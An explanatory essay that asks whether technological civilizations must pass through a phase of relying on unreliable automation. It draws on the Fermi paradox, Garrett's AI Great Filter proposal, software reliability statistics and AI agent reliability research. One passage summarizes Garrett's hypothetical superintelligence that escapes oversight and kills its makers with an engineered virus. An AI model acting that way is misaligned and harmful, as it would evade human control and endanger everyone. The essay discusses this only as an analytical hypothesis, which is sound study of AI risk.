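# Must a civilization pass through a phase of widely deployed but unreliable automation?

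## What the claim says and where it comes from

Astronomers have searched for signs of other technological civilizations for more than sixty years and have found none. One possible explanation is that such civilizations arise but soon destroy themselves, and in one version of this explanation the cause is automation. In this version, a society relies on machines to run the services that keep its people alive, and the machines usually work well but on rare occasions fail badly. Eventually such a failure stops the services, and too few people survive to rebuild. This requires only that people depend on the machines before they are reliable enough, not that the machines be hostile or especially clever.

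### The silence and the Great Filter

The universe looks hospitable to life, yet we see no sign of life beyond Earth. This is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The economist Robin Hanson turned it into an argument about probabilities in *The Great Filter* (1998). He listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads across the stars. They run from a suitable star system and self-copying molecules, through cells, sex and tool-using animals, to humanity's present stage and then large-scale colonization. As far as anyone can tell, nothing around any of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed all nine, so at least one step must be very improbable. Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

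The filter may lie behind humanity, perhaps because life almost never starts. Hanson thought most of it probably lies in those early biological steps, and if he is right, the silence is no evidence of danger ahead, from machines or from anything else. If the filter lies ahead, many civilizations have reached something like the present human stage, and it must have stopped every one of them, because a single one that got through and spread would have ended the silence. Hanson thought it possible, though unlikely, that war or ecological disaster spares only one world in a million, but he noted that even this would leave most of the filter unexplained.

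*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) attributes the silence to the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe, rather than to a single barrier. On that view, a failure of automation could be one hazard among many and would not need to stop nearly every civilization by itself.

### Garrett's proposal

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposed AI as the barrier. He argues that AI develops faster than a civilization can settle other planets. AI advances through data and computing power, with few physical constraints, while settlement has to contend with energy, materials and a harsh environment, and may take many decades or centuries. A civilization therefore encounters dangerous AI while all its members still live on one planet. Garrett suggests that almost all civilizations collapse at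 this stage, within 100 to 200 years of becoming detectable.

He then puts this lifetime into the Drake equation, the standard way of estimating how many civilizations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R\* · fp · ne · fl · fi · ft · L

R\* is the rate at which stars form, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each such system. Of those planets, fl is the fraction on which life appears, fi is the fraction of living worlds that produce intelligence, and ft is the fraction of those that go on to advanced technology. L is how long a civilization keeps transmitting. Garrett estimates the product of the first three factors at about 0.1 and, optimistically, the product of the next three at 0.1 as well. That gives N ≈ 0.01 L, so a lifetime of 100 to 200 years would mean one or two civilizations in the galaxy, which present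 surveys would very probably miss.

The result is consistent with the silence but gives little support to AI as the cause. Garrett inferred L from the assumption that an AI catastrophe happens before a civilization can leave its planet, and any other catastrophe on the same timetable would give the same N. He also mentions that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the middle factors. With those values, the galaxy would be quiet however long civilizations last.

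His optimistic numbers also require a very strong filter. A coefficient of 0.01 means one new civilization per century. If that rate held for five billion years, the galaxy would have produced 50 million civilizations, and a survival rate of one in a million would have left fifty free to spread. For the expected number of survivors to fall below one, the chance of survival has to be less than one in 50 million.

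Garrett expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human minds, to outpace any oversight. It might come to see its makers as a nuisance and could kill them, for instance with an engineered virus. This part of his case fits the silence worst, because the AI would still exist after its makers were gone. Garrett notes that a post-biological civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread through the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) adds that it is hard to see why a civilization with AI and self-running industry would not send out at least some quiet probes.

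Most of the rest of Garrett's argument would hold for machines that are merely fallible. He argues that competition between countries favours early adoption over safeguards, that regulation will lag behind the technology, that civilizations will probably misjudge its effects, and that a society on one planet has a single point of failure. These claims don't depend on superintelligence. His war scenario doesn't either. In it, AI is used in weapons and real-time defence decisions, and its speed turns a crisis into a nuclear war that ends "both artificial and biological technical civilisations". He also allows that AI short of superintelligence may need a biological civilization to support it.

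Those parts, without the superintelligence, make up nearly all of the claim at issue. According to the claim, every technological society starts running its power, water, food and medicine on automated systems before those systems are safe enough for the job. A rare failure then stops many services at once, and so many people die that the society never recovers. The machines still need people to repair and replace them (they have not reached what can be called the self-maintenance threshold), so they stop too, and no AI survives for anyone to see.

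### Older versions of the idea

E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops* describes something close to this phase. Humanity lives underground in single cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies food, air, light, medicine and conversation. Nobody alive understands the whole Machine. The authorities abolish the respirators that let people visit the surface, and hardly anyone minds. Then gasping noises appear in the music and the bath water begins to stink. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, get no remedy, and grow used to the defects. When beds fail to appear all over the world, the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Communication breaks down everywhere without warning, and then the light and air fail.

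The story has the dependence, the lost fallback and the failure of the repair system. But Forster's Machine once deserved its users' trust and decays as the knowledge behind it dies out, whereas the modern claim is about people trusting automation too early. Forster also leaves survivors, who live on the surface hidden "in the mist and the ferns", so a collapse of that kind would not silence a planet for good. Hanson saw the same difficulty with social collapse in general. To silence a planet permanently, a collapse would have to be far more severe than any in history and leave nothing "to rise from the ashes and try again".

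The idea that all civilizations face such a test came from astronomers. Sebastian von Hoerner, a German radio astronomer, published an early version in *Science* in 1961. According to Time magazine, he supposed that technology on most worlds is driven by a fight for supremacy, which often ends in destruction, and a desire for an easy life, which often ends in physical or mental degeneration. The part about the easy life resembles Forster. Von Hoerner later argued in *Astronomical Aspects of Interstellar Communication* (1973) that technical intelligence leads "of necessity" into severe crises. He named four, none of which is automation: population explosion, self-destruction, genetic degeneration and stagnation.

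His treatment of war does contain an argument used in the automation claim. Suppose weapon systems become obsolete about every seven years, and each changeover carries a 10 per cent chance of war. The chance of staying at peace through n changeovers is 0.9ⁿ, which falls below one half after about 46 years. Even if a risk looks tolerable each time, the bad outcome becomes more likely than not if a society stays exposed to it for long enough.

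Von Hoerner also extended his argument from Earth to other civilizations. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975) he wrote that three of the crises arise so naturally and predictably that one can reasonably assume their "general occurrence among emerging civilisations". One of the three, the population crisis, can now be checked against events. The curve that best fitted two thousand years of population figures ran to infinity in 2026, which he took as a sign of drastic change within a few decades, through great effort or deep suffering. It is now 2026, and population growth has slowed to less than half its 1972 rate without any general breakdown. That is some reason for caution about crises that look inevitable when Earth is the only example. Von Hoerner also had doubts about universal rules. In *FORUM*, a 1979 magazine interview with Mirjana Gearhart, he considered whether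 civilizations must stagnate to survive, and said he could not see this holding "without an exception or two in a billion of cases".

The best-known phrase for the test is "technological adolescence", which Carl Sagan used in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1979). He argued that a single message from space would prove that a civilization can survive this phase, since the senders had. The dangers he had in mind were nuclear arsenals, national hatreds, growing populations, shortages and damage to the environment. He thought it premature to conclude from the lack of signals that every civilization fails. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, applies the phrase to AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He calls the passage "both turbulent and inevitable", but the risks at the top of his list are AI systems with harmful aims and people who misuse AI. The idea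 of a common test and the idea of a society that dies when its machine fails are both old, but neither von Hoerner nor Sagan combined them in these works.

### The terms, with a waterworks

Much of the disagreement about the claim comes from people using words like "competent" and "reliable" loosely. To distinguish these terms, suppose a small town buys an automatic controller for its waterworks. Every hour, the controller sets how much disinfectant to add to the water, a job operators used to do by hand.

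*Capability* is what a system can do at its best or on average, and engineers usually measure it as a success rate. If the controller picks the right dose in 99.9 per cent of hours, its capability is 99.9 per cent, and it is wrong for about nine hours a year. *Reliability* is how consistently and predictably it succeeds over repeated use. Two controllers with the same success rate can differ in reliability. One might go wrong only when a particular sensor clogs, which the staff can learn to watch for, while the other might get the same readings on two mornings and dose correctly on only one.

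*Robustness* is how well the system keeps working when conditions differ from those it was built or tested for. For example, a flood might wash farm waste into the reservoir once in thirty years. The controller has never treated such water, so its excellent score on ordinary days is weak evidence of how it will perform.

Clean water is a *critical function*, a service whose loss would kill many people or stop other essential services. *Dependence* is the share of critical functions that would stop if the automated systems failed. The town's dependence is low while the old operators can still dose the water by hand when the controller breaks. Dependence rises once they have retired and nobody has maintained the manual valves, even if the controller stays the same.

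The *trust threshold* is the failure rate at which people hand a function over to a machine. The *safety threshold* is the lower failure rate at which doing so no longer risks catastrophe. Suppose the council watches the controller for a year, sees nine wrong hours and no illness, and ends the night shift, but the safety threshold for this town is one wrong hour in a century. The council has accepted a failure rate 900 times the safe one. The *unreliable phase* is the period in which critical functions depend on systems that have passed the trust threshold but not the safety threshold. The town is in a small version of this phase until the controller improves that much or the town brings its operators back. It would have avoided the phase if the council had insisted on one wrong hour in a century from the start.

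Many systems have to fail together to end a civilization, which can survive the poisoning of one town. This could happen if every waterworks in the country ran the same controller and received the same faulty update. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when systems fail together because they share a design, a model or a supplier.

### What is in dispute

The claim combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the unreliable phase occurs on Earth, which is a matter of observing how AI systems fail, who relies on them, and what would still work without them. The second is whether it would occur everywhere. It would then have to be a *convergent stage*, one that independent civilizations reach through general causes, whatever their history or biology. With only one known civilization, it is debatable even what kind of evidence should count. The third is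 whether the phase would be long and dangerous enough to matter, since a phase that every society goes through in five years, with only local failures, would not filter out any of them.

To explain the silence, nearly every civilization must go through the phase, and nearly all of them must die in it. To justify worry about Earth, the phase only has to happen here and carry a serious risk, whatever happens on other planets.

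Writers and engineers could take three positions. The first is that every technological society goes through the phase, because the pressures that lead people to trust a machine before it is safe are the same everywhere. The second is that any system competent enough to run a whole society could also cope with rare crises, so the phase would be brief or never begin. The third is that the phase is possible but avoidable, because a society can keep its fallbacks or refuse to trust unreliable machines, and whether it does so depends on its institutions and history.

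## The case that every technological society goes through this phase

The phase is universal only if societies come to trust automation before it is safe, for reasons that would hold on any planet. Human gullibility would not be enough, because another species might lack it. The argument therefore starts with an observation about human drivers and moves on to possible causes that don't depend on anything human.

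### The valley of AI trust

In 2020 the robotics researcher Gregory Stein named this problem the "valley of AI trust" on his blog, Caches to Caches. The valley is a dip in overall safety that comes from adopting automation too early. Machines take over a job that people did better, at least in some circumstances, and safety recovers only once the machines improve.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the vehicle-technology company Mobileye assumed that people would accept a machine driver only if it was a thousand times safer than a human. Human driving kills roughly one person per million hours, so a machine could kill only one per billion hours, which they compared to the chance of a wing coming off an aircraft in flight. Three years later, Stein was surprised by how readily people had handed over their driving, and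 replied that the wide use of Tesla's Autopilot had already proved this assumption wrong.

Autopilot is an imperfect test, since the driver has to supervise it and the proposed standard was for cars that replace the driver. But passengers now ride in driverless taxis such as Waymo's without the proof that the engineers expected people to want, since no operator has the billions of hours of driving needed to show that its cars meet the standard.

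The universal claim requires only that the trust threshold be looser than the safety threshold, wherever the two lie, so it doesn't depend on whether one in a billion was the right standard. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, notes that aviation's similar figure came from decades of expert deliberation and public commitment, and finds no way to derive such a number from engineering alone. Another species might tolerate more deaths or fewer.

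Stein blamed the valley on companies that profit from being first, consumers who don't know when a system will fail, and hype. He thought people could avoid it by being more sceptical. His explanation is therefore partly about human psychology. To extend it to every technological society, we need causes that would also affect careful, well-informed beings.

### Costs that fall on others

One such cause is that the party who decides to automate usually bears only part of the damage when the automation fails. Suppose a company can automate a plant and save s dollars a year. A failure would cost the company l dollars, and it would cost everyone together, the company included, L dollars. With f failures a year, the company comes out ahead if s is greater than f × l, while society comes out ahead only if s is greater than f × L. The break-even failure rates are:

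company: f = s / l

society: f = s / L

Suppose automation saves a company $10 million a year, and each failure costs the company $100 million and society $10 billion in total. The company will automate once the system fails less than once a decade, but society should wait until it fails less than once in a thousand years. This hundredfold gap is L / l. It doesn't depend on the saving, so making the automation more useful loosens both thresholds by the same factor.

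The example assumes that the company keeps the whole benefit. If cheaper power were worth another $90 million a year to its customers, society's break-even rate would rise to 0.01, and the gap would shrink to a factor of ten. In general, an owner automates too early when its share of the gains is larger than its share of the losses. That may or may not be true for ordinary accidents, but it is almost certainly true for a failure that cuts off a country's water or power, because a company cannot lose more than it owns.

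Using society's break-even rate as the safety threshold is also lenient. A country can absorb a $10 billion loss once in a thousand years, but no yearly savings would compensate for the end of the country.

This mechanism is economic, and it operates even though the company in the example knows the failure rate exactly and reasons correctly. The same gap would appear in any species where one party decides and others bear most of the loss. It would not appear where a single planner counted every loss, or where the law made owners bear the full loss. Some penalties on Earth push owners closer to bearing it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an accident in San Francisco in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim under a Cruise driverless taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Cruise lost its licence to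 operate in the city, partly because it handled the aftermath badly. A company that expects to lose its whole business over one accident has a much stricter trust threshold than the simple calculation suggests.

### What testing cannot show

An owner who did want to wait for the safety threshold would have trouble knowing when the machine had reached it. Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If this chance is below 5 per cent for some value of λ, then a clean run of n hours rules out that value, and anything higher, with 95 per cent confidence. The borderline case is

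e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3 / n.

Under the statistical rule of three, someone would have to run a system for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per billion hours.

Less demanding targets are also hard to confirm. The waterworks controller described earlier had a safety threshold of one wrong hour in a century, so one town would need 300 years of perfect operation to confirm it. Three hundred towns could do it in one year, but they would all be relying on the controller for their drinking water before it had been shown to be safe. Pooling their records also works only for faults that occur independently in each town. If a faulty update would hit every controller on the same day, a year in 300 towns provides only one year of evidence about faulty updates.

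Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testers would have to run a flight computer, on average, to see a single failure if its chance of failing on a ten-hour flight were one in a billion. With one copy it would take more than a million years, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. They added that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such systems.

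In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result from a different direction. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion of a program should expect after watching it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand hours without failure, the program therefore has an even chance of lasting another thousand, but only about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million. An observer who ends such a test confident that the program will last a million hours must have been nearly as confident before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini argued that even if engineers built a system this reliable, they would not know it until it had been used a great deal.

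For driverless cars, the best-known figures come from Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND. American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The authors worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves by comparison, and how long it would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour:

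| What the test has to show, with 95 per cent confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the cars never crash | 1.6 million | 1 month |
| Death rate no higher than that of human drivers, if the cars never kill anyone | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The cars' death rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is in fact 20 per cent lower (and 80 per cent power) | 11 billion | 500 years |

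The contrast between the first two rows helps explain why people tend to trust machines early. A month of driving can show that a car avoids ordinary crashes, but gathering the same kind of evidence about deaths takes about 170 times as long. Anyone who learns from experience will therefore have good reason to trust a machine's everyday competence long before they have good evidence about its rare failures.

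In 2025 the software engineering researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly on a mailing list for safety engineers, because 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that regulators have to decide whether to allow a car onto the roads in large numbers before such a fleet can exist, so its mileage can't inform that decision. His reply seems right, and it helps the case for a universal phase. If many people use a machine, the evidence about its safety can come quickly, but they are relying on it before they have that evidence.

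The arithmetic behind this mechanism would be the same for any species, but it doesn't show that an unproven machine is unsafe, or that anyone will use it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their earlier paper and listed the options as deploying a system with limited confidence, not deploying it, or setting a less strict requirement, at least at first. A patient society could choose not to deploy, so the limits of testing produce the unreliable phase only if something else, such as money or rivalry, pushes people to go ahead.

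Psychology may also push societies into this phase, but it is a poor basis for a universal claim. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, warn that when AI does some tasks very well, even experienced users and the people who build it may stop questioning it. But RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) cites studies in which people had little tolerance for mistakes made by machines. Since human attitudes are this mixed, we can't predict those of another species. Some complacency, however, doesn't depend on a particular psychology. A system that fails disastrously once in thirty years on average has a 72 per cent chance of getting through its first decade without a disaster. Any creature that judges machines by their record would probably find such a decade reassuring.

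### Faults that appear only in use

The usual way to make a system more reliable is to run it until it fails, fix the cause, and run it again. Littlewood and Strigini used test data from a military-style command and control system to show that this method has diminishing returns. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They explained that engineers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves many faults that each appear very rarely.

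Large software systems can contain many faults that rarely cause errors. In data from some of these systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A laboratory that runs ten copies for a year has a 0.2 per cent chance of encountering any particular one of these faults. Once 10,000 customers are running the software, the same fault will appear about twice a year. Wide use exposes such faults because it provides far more hours of running than any laboratory can.

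Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to debug software without using it widely. They extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed bugs from six small programs one at a time. One program would need 23 bugs removed before it was reliable enough for a flight computer, and finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

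AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, make the problem harder because they can fail in many ways. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) studies the chance that an agent's next task will produce a new kind of failure. This is like estimating the chance that the next animal seen in a forest will belong to a new species. A standard estimate divides the number of species seen exactly once by the total number of animals seen. If 1,000 test runs have produced five kinds of failure seen only once each, the chance of a new kind on the next run is about 0.5 per cent.

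Li and colleagues devised a method that gives developers, after every run, an upper limit on the chance that the next one will bring a new kind of failure. The limit stays valid even if developers stop testing as soon as it looks low enough. The researchers also prove that, under mild assumptions, this chance never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero. But by the rule of three, showing that fewer than one run in a million will bring a new kind of failure takes about three million runs, even if none of them fails. The limit also doesn't measure how bad a new failure would be.

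Even a careful society has a reason to deploy automation before it is reliable. According to RAND, driverless cars improve faster the more they drive, so putting them on the roads sooner makes them safer sooner. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND modelled 500 possible futures, and in every one, early introduction saved more lives in the long run. In one pair of scenarios, cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020 and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. If regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070.

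This argument doesn't depend on greed or conflict of interest, so even a single planner who counts every loss could accept it. But it has two weaknesses as support for the automation claim. First, the cars in the early scenario are already safer than the drivers they replace, so there is no valley. Second, road accidents kill a few people at a time, so the survivors can learn from them, which isn't possible after a failure that destroys the society. A sensible planner would therefore treat the water supply differently from cars. The planner could still go wrong by judging a widely shared system on a long record of small, separate failures, which would contain little information about a common-mode failure.

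Learning from use also has limits. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that in some large systems reliability levels off once a fix is as likely to do harm as good. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that changing a single line of a car's planning software restarts the count of miles, because nobody can be sure the change was harmless. Old versions may also stay in use long after better ones exist. Arnold and Toner note that airlines, stock exchanges and government agencies still rely on COBOL, a programming language from 1960, and suggest that the AI models of 2020 could last as long.

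The core of this mechanism is logical and applies to any civilization, since a fault that appears once in 5,000 years of running takes about 5,000 years of running to find. The number of such faults in a system is an empirical question, and the data come from programs that humans wrote. Another species might write software with fewer such faults, but it would still need a great deal of running time to confirm this.

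### Rivals who do not wait

Competition can make early deployment the best choice even for a company that pays for all its own accidents. Suppose two companies share a market worth $100 million a year, and automating before the system is safe costs a company $20 million a year in accidents. If one automates and the other waits, the first takes $90 million and leaves the other $10 million.

| | The other company waits | The other company automates |
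|---|---|---|
| **This company waits** | earns $50 million | earns $10 million |
| **This company automates** | earns $70 million | earns $30 million |

Automating earns a company $20 million more than waiting, whatever the other company does. So both automate, and each earns $30 million instead of the $50 million it would have earned had both waited. Waiting becomes the better choice only when accidents cost more than $40 million a year.

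The car industry shows signs of this pressure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed that the race towards self-driving cars seemed to be mainly about who would be first on the road. Arnold and Toner expect similar pressure on companies, governments and armed forces, whose leaders may not fully understand the risks and may face competitors willing to move quickly.

Waiting can be dangerous when states are rivals. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones. Defending against an enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, but simple, conservative designs are better at preventing a system's own faults. Given the enemy, a general may be right to accept an unreliable air defence computer. Garrett's war scenario is persuasive for the same reason, since being slower than the enemy is dangerous for either side.

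But competing companies don't always gain by rushing. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could halt the whole industry. If customers and regulators punish failure severely enough, the accident costs in the table rise above $40 million and both companies wait.

This mechanism is also economic, or more precisely strategic, and applies wherever several independent groups cannot make binding agreements with each other. Such groups are probably common, because evolution produces competitors, but it is hard to see why every technological society must have them. Some might unite under one government before they automate. On Garrett's optimistic numbers, the galaxy would have produced about 50 million civilizations, so if even one in a thousand had united in time, 50,000 would have escaped this pressure. They still could not prove their machines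 safe by testing, but they would have less reason to use them without that proof.

### Simulation, redundancy and proof

An engineer could object that nobody has to wait for a system to fail to learn how reliable it is. Engineers can run simulations faster than real time, add backup systems to catch errors, and prove mathematically that a program is correct. If these methods can replace operating experience, a society could reach the safety threshold before it depends on the machines.

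Simulation works best for systems that make few decisions. The waterworks controller makes one an hour, so 300 years of operation is about 2.6 million decisions. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could test them all in three days. But the results depend on how realistic the simulated water is. If the programmers never thought of farm waste in the reservoir, three days of perfect scores don't show how the controller would handle the flood. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the simulated environment was realistic and whether the program that marked the answers was right.

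Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that validating a traffic simulator is as hard as validating a self-driving car. Even if a simulator perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving program, a new version of the program might occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator will miss this danger if none of its simulated drivers react as those humans would.

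Redundancy looks more powerful in theory, but Butler and Finelli showed how much its benefit depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each decision, and each is wrong once in a million times. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same decision is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. At one decision per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of failure in any given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent.

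Experiments have not supported the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one team's program fail is more likely to make another's fail. In their review *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still found clear evidence that redundancy gives some gain over a single version. But measuring that gain at very low failure rates would again take centuries of testing.

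Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues nevertheless believe that a car maker could reach one fatality per billion hours with only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Their method combines formal rules for safe driving with at least two independent sensing systems for every object on the road. These systems are more plausibly independent than programs that do the same job, because a camera and a radar work on different physical principles. The estimate still fails if something like fog or shared software can defeat both.

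Proof doesn't rely on statistics, and machine-checked proofs have recently become much easier to produce. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. It can show that the waterworks controller always follows its specification without showing that the specification covers farm waste. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* also argues that formal verification is tractable only for systems whose designers planned for it.

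The best answer to the testing problem is to combine several kinds of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use this approach to explain how aircraft can be safe although nobody tests them for 115,000 years. Engineers first study the design until they are, for example, 95 per cent confident that it contains no serious faults. With that confidence, a test of n hours without failure supports a prediction of about 10n more hours without failure, instead of only n. The manufacturer also doesn't need assurance for the fleet's whole life on the first day. The few aircraft that fly in the first year might need assurance for 100,000 hours, which would require a test of 10,000 hours. The first year's record then supports flying more aircraft in the second year, and so on.

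A society that followed this method could extend its dependence only as fast as its evidence allowed. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the earliest users face more risk than later ones, but argue that the risk can be tolerable from the start. But the method requires conditions to stay much the same and companies to expand slowly while their rivals may be expanding fast.

It also requires engineers to understand the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for present AI, because its inner workings come from training on examples and are largely opaque. They recommend surrounding an AI system with simpler ones that engineers can analyse fully, and relying on the AI itself as little as possible. They acknowledge that this is difficult for some jobs. For example, a system that guards against a self-driving car's mistakes has to recognize other vehicles, and it usually needs AI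 to do that.

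## The case that competence brings robustness with it

Running a whole country requires handling exceptions. Dosing water on an ordinary day takes little skill, so the waterworks controller could do that well and still fail in a flood. In a power grid, simple devices have long done much of the routine work, such as cutting off faulty lines and keeping generators at the right speed, so the human operators spend much of their time on exceptions. A storm brings down one line while another is out for repair, or a gas delivery fails on the coldest night of the year. Supply chains are similar, since late ships and closed roads are normal. A system that can't handle exceptions therefore can't do the job, however well it scores on quiet days, and nobody would have a reason to put it in charge of everything.

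People would also notice an unreliable system early. Suppose a regional grid has fifty minor emergencies a year. A system that mishandled one in ten would cause about five incidents in its first year, and its owner would probably bring the human operators back. A system that kept the job for long would have dealt with hundreds of different problems. That record might be stronger evidence of reliability than test statistics suggest, because skill carries over between problems. A good water-treatment engineer who has never seen a flood can often work out how farm waste washed into the supply will affect the disinfectant, and a sufficiently capable machine could do the same.

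If this is right, the trust threshold and the safety threshold lie close together.

### A system that is always right

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) respond to a more abstract version of this argument. They measured the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, and anticipated the objection that this is redundant because a capable enough model will also be reliable. A model that always succeeds is trivially consistent, since its results never vary. It is also trivially well calibrated (its confidence matches its success rate), since it can claim complete certainty every time and be right. They compare this to fairness, where a classifier that makes no errors can't make more errors about one group than about another.

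Rabanser and colleagues accept that competence brings robustness when accuracy is perfect, but call this "practically vacuous" because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Two imperfect systems with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. One might always fail on the same few tasks, which its owners can identify and leave to people, while the other might fail on different tasks each time. The damage can also differ. In one of their examples, two agents that manage files both succeed 80 per cent of the time, but one occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

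The limit argument is somewhat stronger than this answer implies, at least for consistency. If a system succeeds in 99.9 per cent of its attempts, the chance that two independent attempts at the same task have different outcomes is at most 2 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.2 per cent. A system can therefore become very consistent without being perfect. But high accuracy doesn't limit the damage from a failure in the same way. The one attempt in a thousand that fails could misname a folder or poison a reservoir, and this difference matters much more to a civilization's survival than consistency does.

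In *New Paper*, a blog post about the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that a system doing high-stakes autonomous work must be between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent reliable. They don't think agents built on language models are on track to reach that level, and they expect the step from 99 to 99.9 per cent to be about as hard as the step from 90 to 99. Even 99.999 per cent would not be enough for the waterworks, where the town's safety threshold was one wrong hour in a century. A controller that reliable would be wrong for one hour in about 11 years. In a country with a thousand such towns, one of them would have a wrong hour about every four days.

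### Proofs written by AI

Competent AI could also make a society more robust by repairing the other systems that society depends on. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most software. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this work took a few weeks.

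The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether any crash it. Claude instead proved that the compiled programs would finish without a crash or a memory error on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established this. In the process, Claude found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years.

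People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude, because a separate program, the kernel of the proof checker Rocq, checked them and would have rejected a faulty proof. An unreliable author can therefore produce very reliable software when a reliable checker exists. This supports the reply, since it gives a society a way to remove some rare faults before anyone depends on the software.

But the guarantee is narrow. According to EconoTimes, it covers 239 specified entry points and doesn't show that the libraries have no other bugs. It also applies to a mathematical model of a processor and of the Linux operating system, with each program running as a single thread, while a real chip can overheat or wear out. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, the software researcher Keles (2026) points out that users still have to trust the definitions, the models of the machine and the proof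 checker. Even well-known, extensively peer-reviewed verified systems turned out to have bugs.

A specification can also be wrong in subtler ways than leaving out cases such as the farm waste. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that does this kind of verification, gives an example from a test of AI models that translate mathematics into formal language. The test gave the models a deliberately false step, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One model translated it with x as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Similarly, a proof that the waterworks controller doses safely whenever the tank holds a negative amount of water would be valid for every controller, including dangerous ones.

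Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes deciding what to prove and checking that the formal model matches the real program. In one set of tests, leading AI models wrote formal descriptions of existing software. These descriptions scored near 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the code.

Critical functions also depend on physical equipment, and even a perfect program can't open a jammed valve. It is much harder to write a specification for feeding a country than for a software library that must not crash. The proofs cover the libraries and not Claude, so they don't show how an AI system like Claude would behave if it ran the food supply itself.

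### What an average hides

An average success rate can even favour the more dangerous of two systems. Two controllers might each dose a town's water for thirty years. The first is wrong in 0.1 per cent of hours, scattered at random, or about 263 hours in total. The second is wrong only during a three-day flood, but for all 72 hours of it. An owner who compared averages would choose the second, which is right 99.97 per cent of the time against 99.9 for the first. The town would then get three days of unsafe water while its reservoir was full of farm waste.

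Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time but causes catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent.

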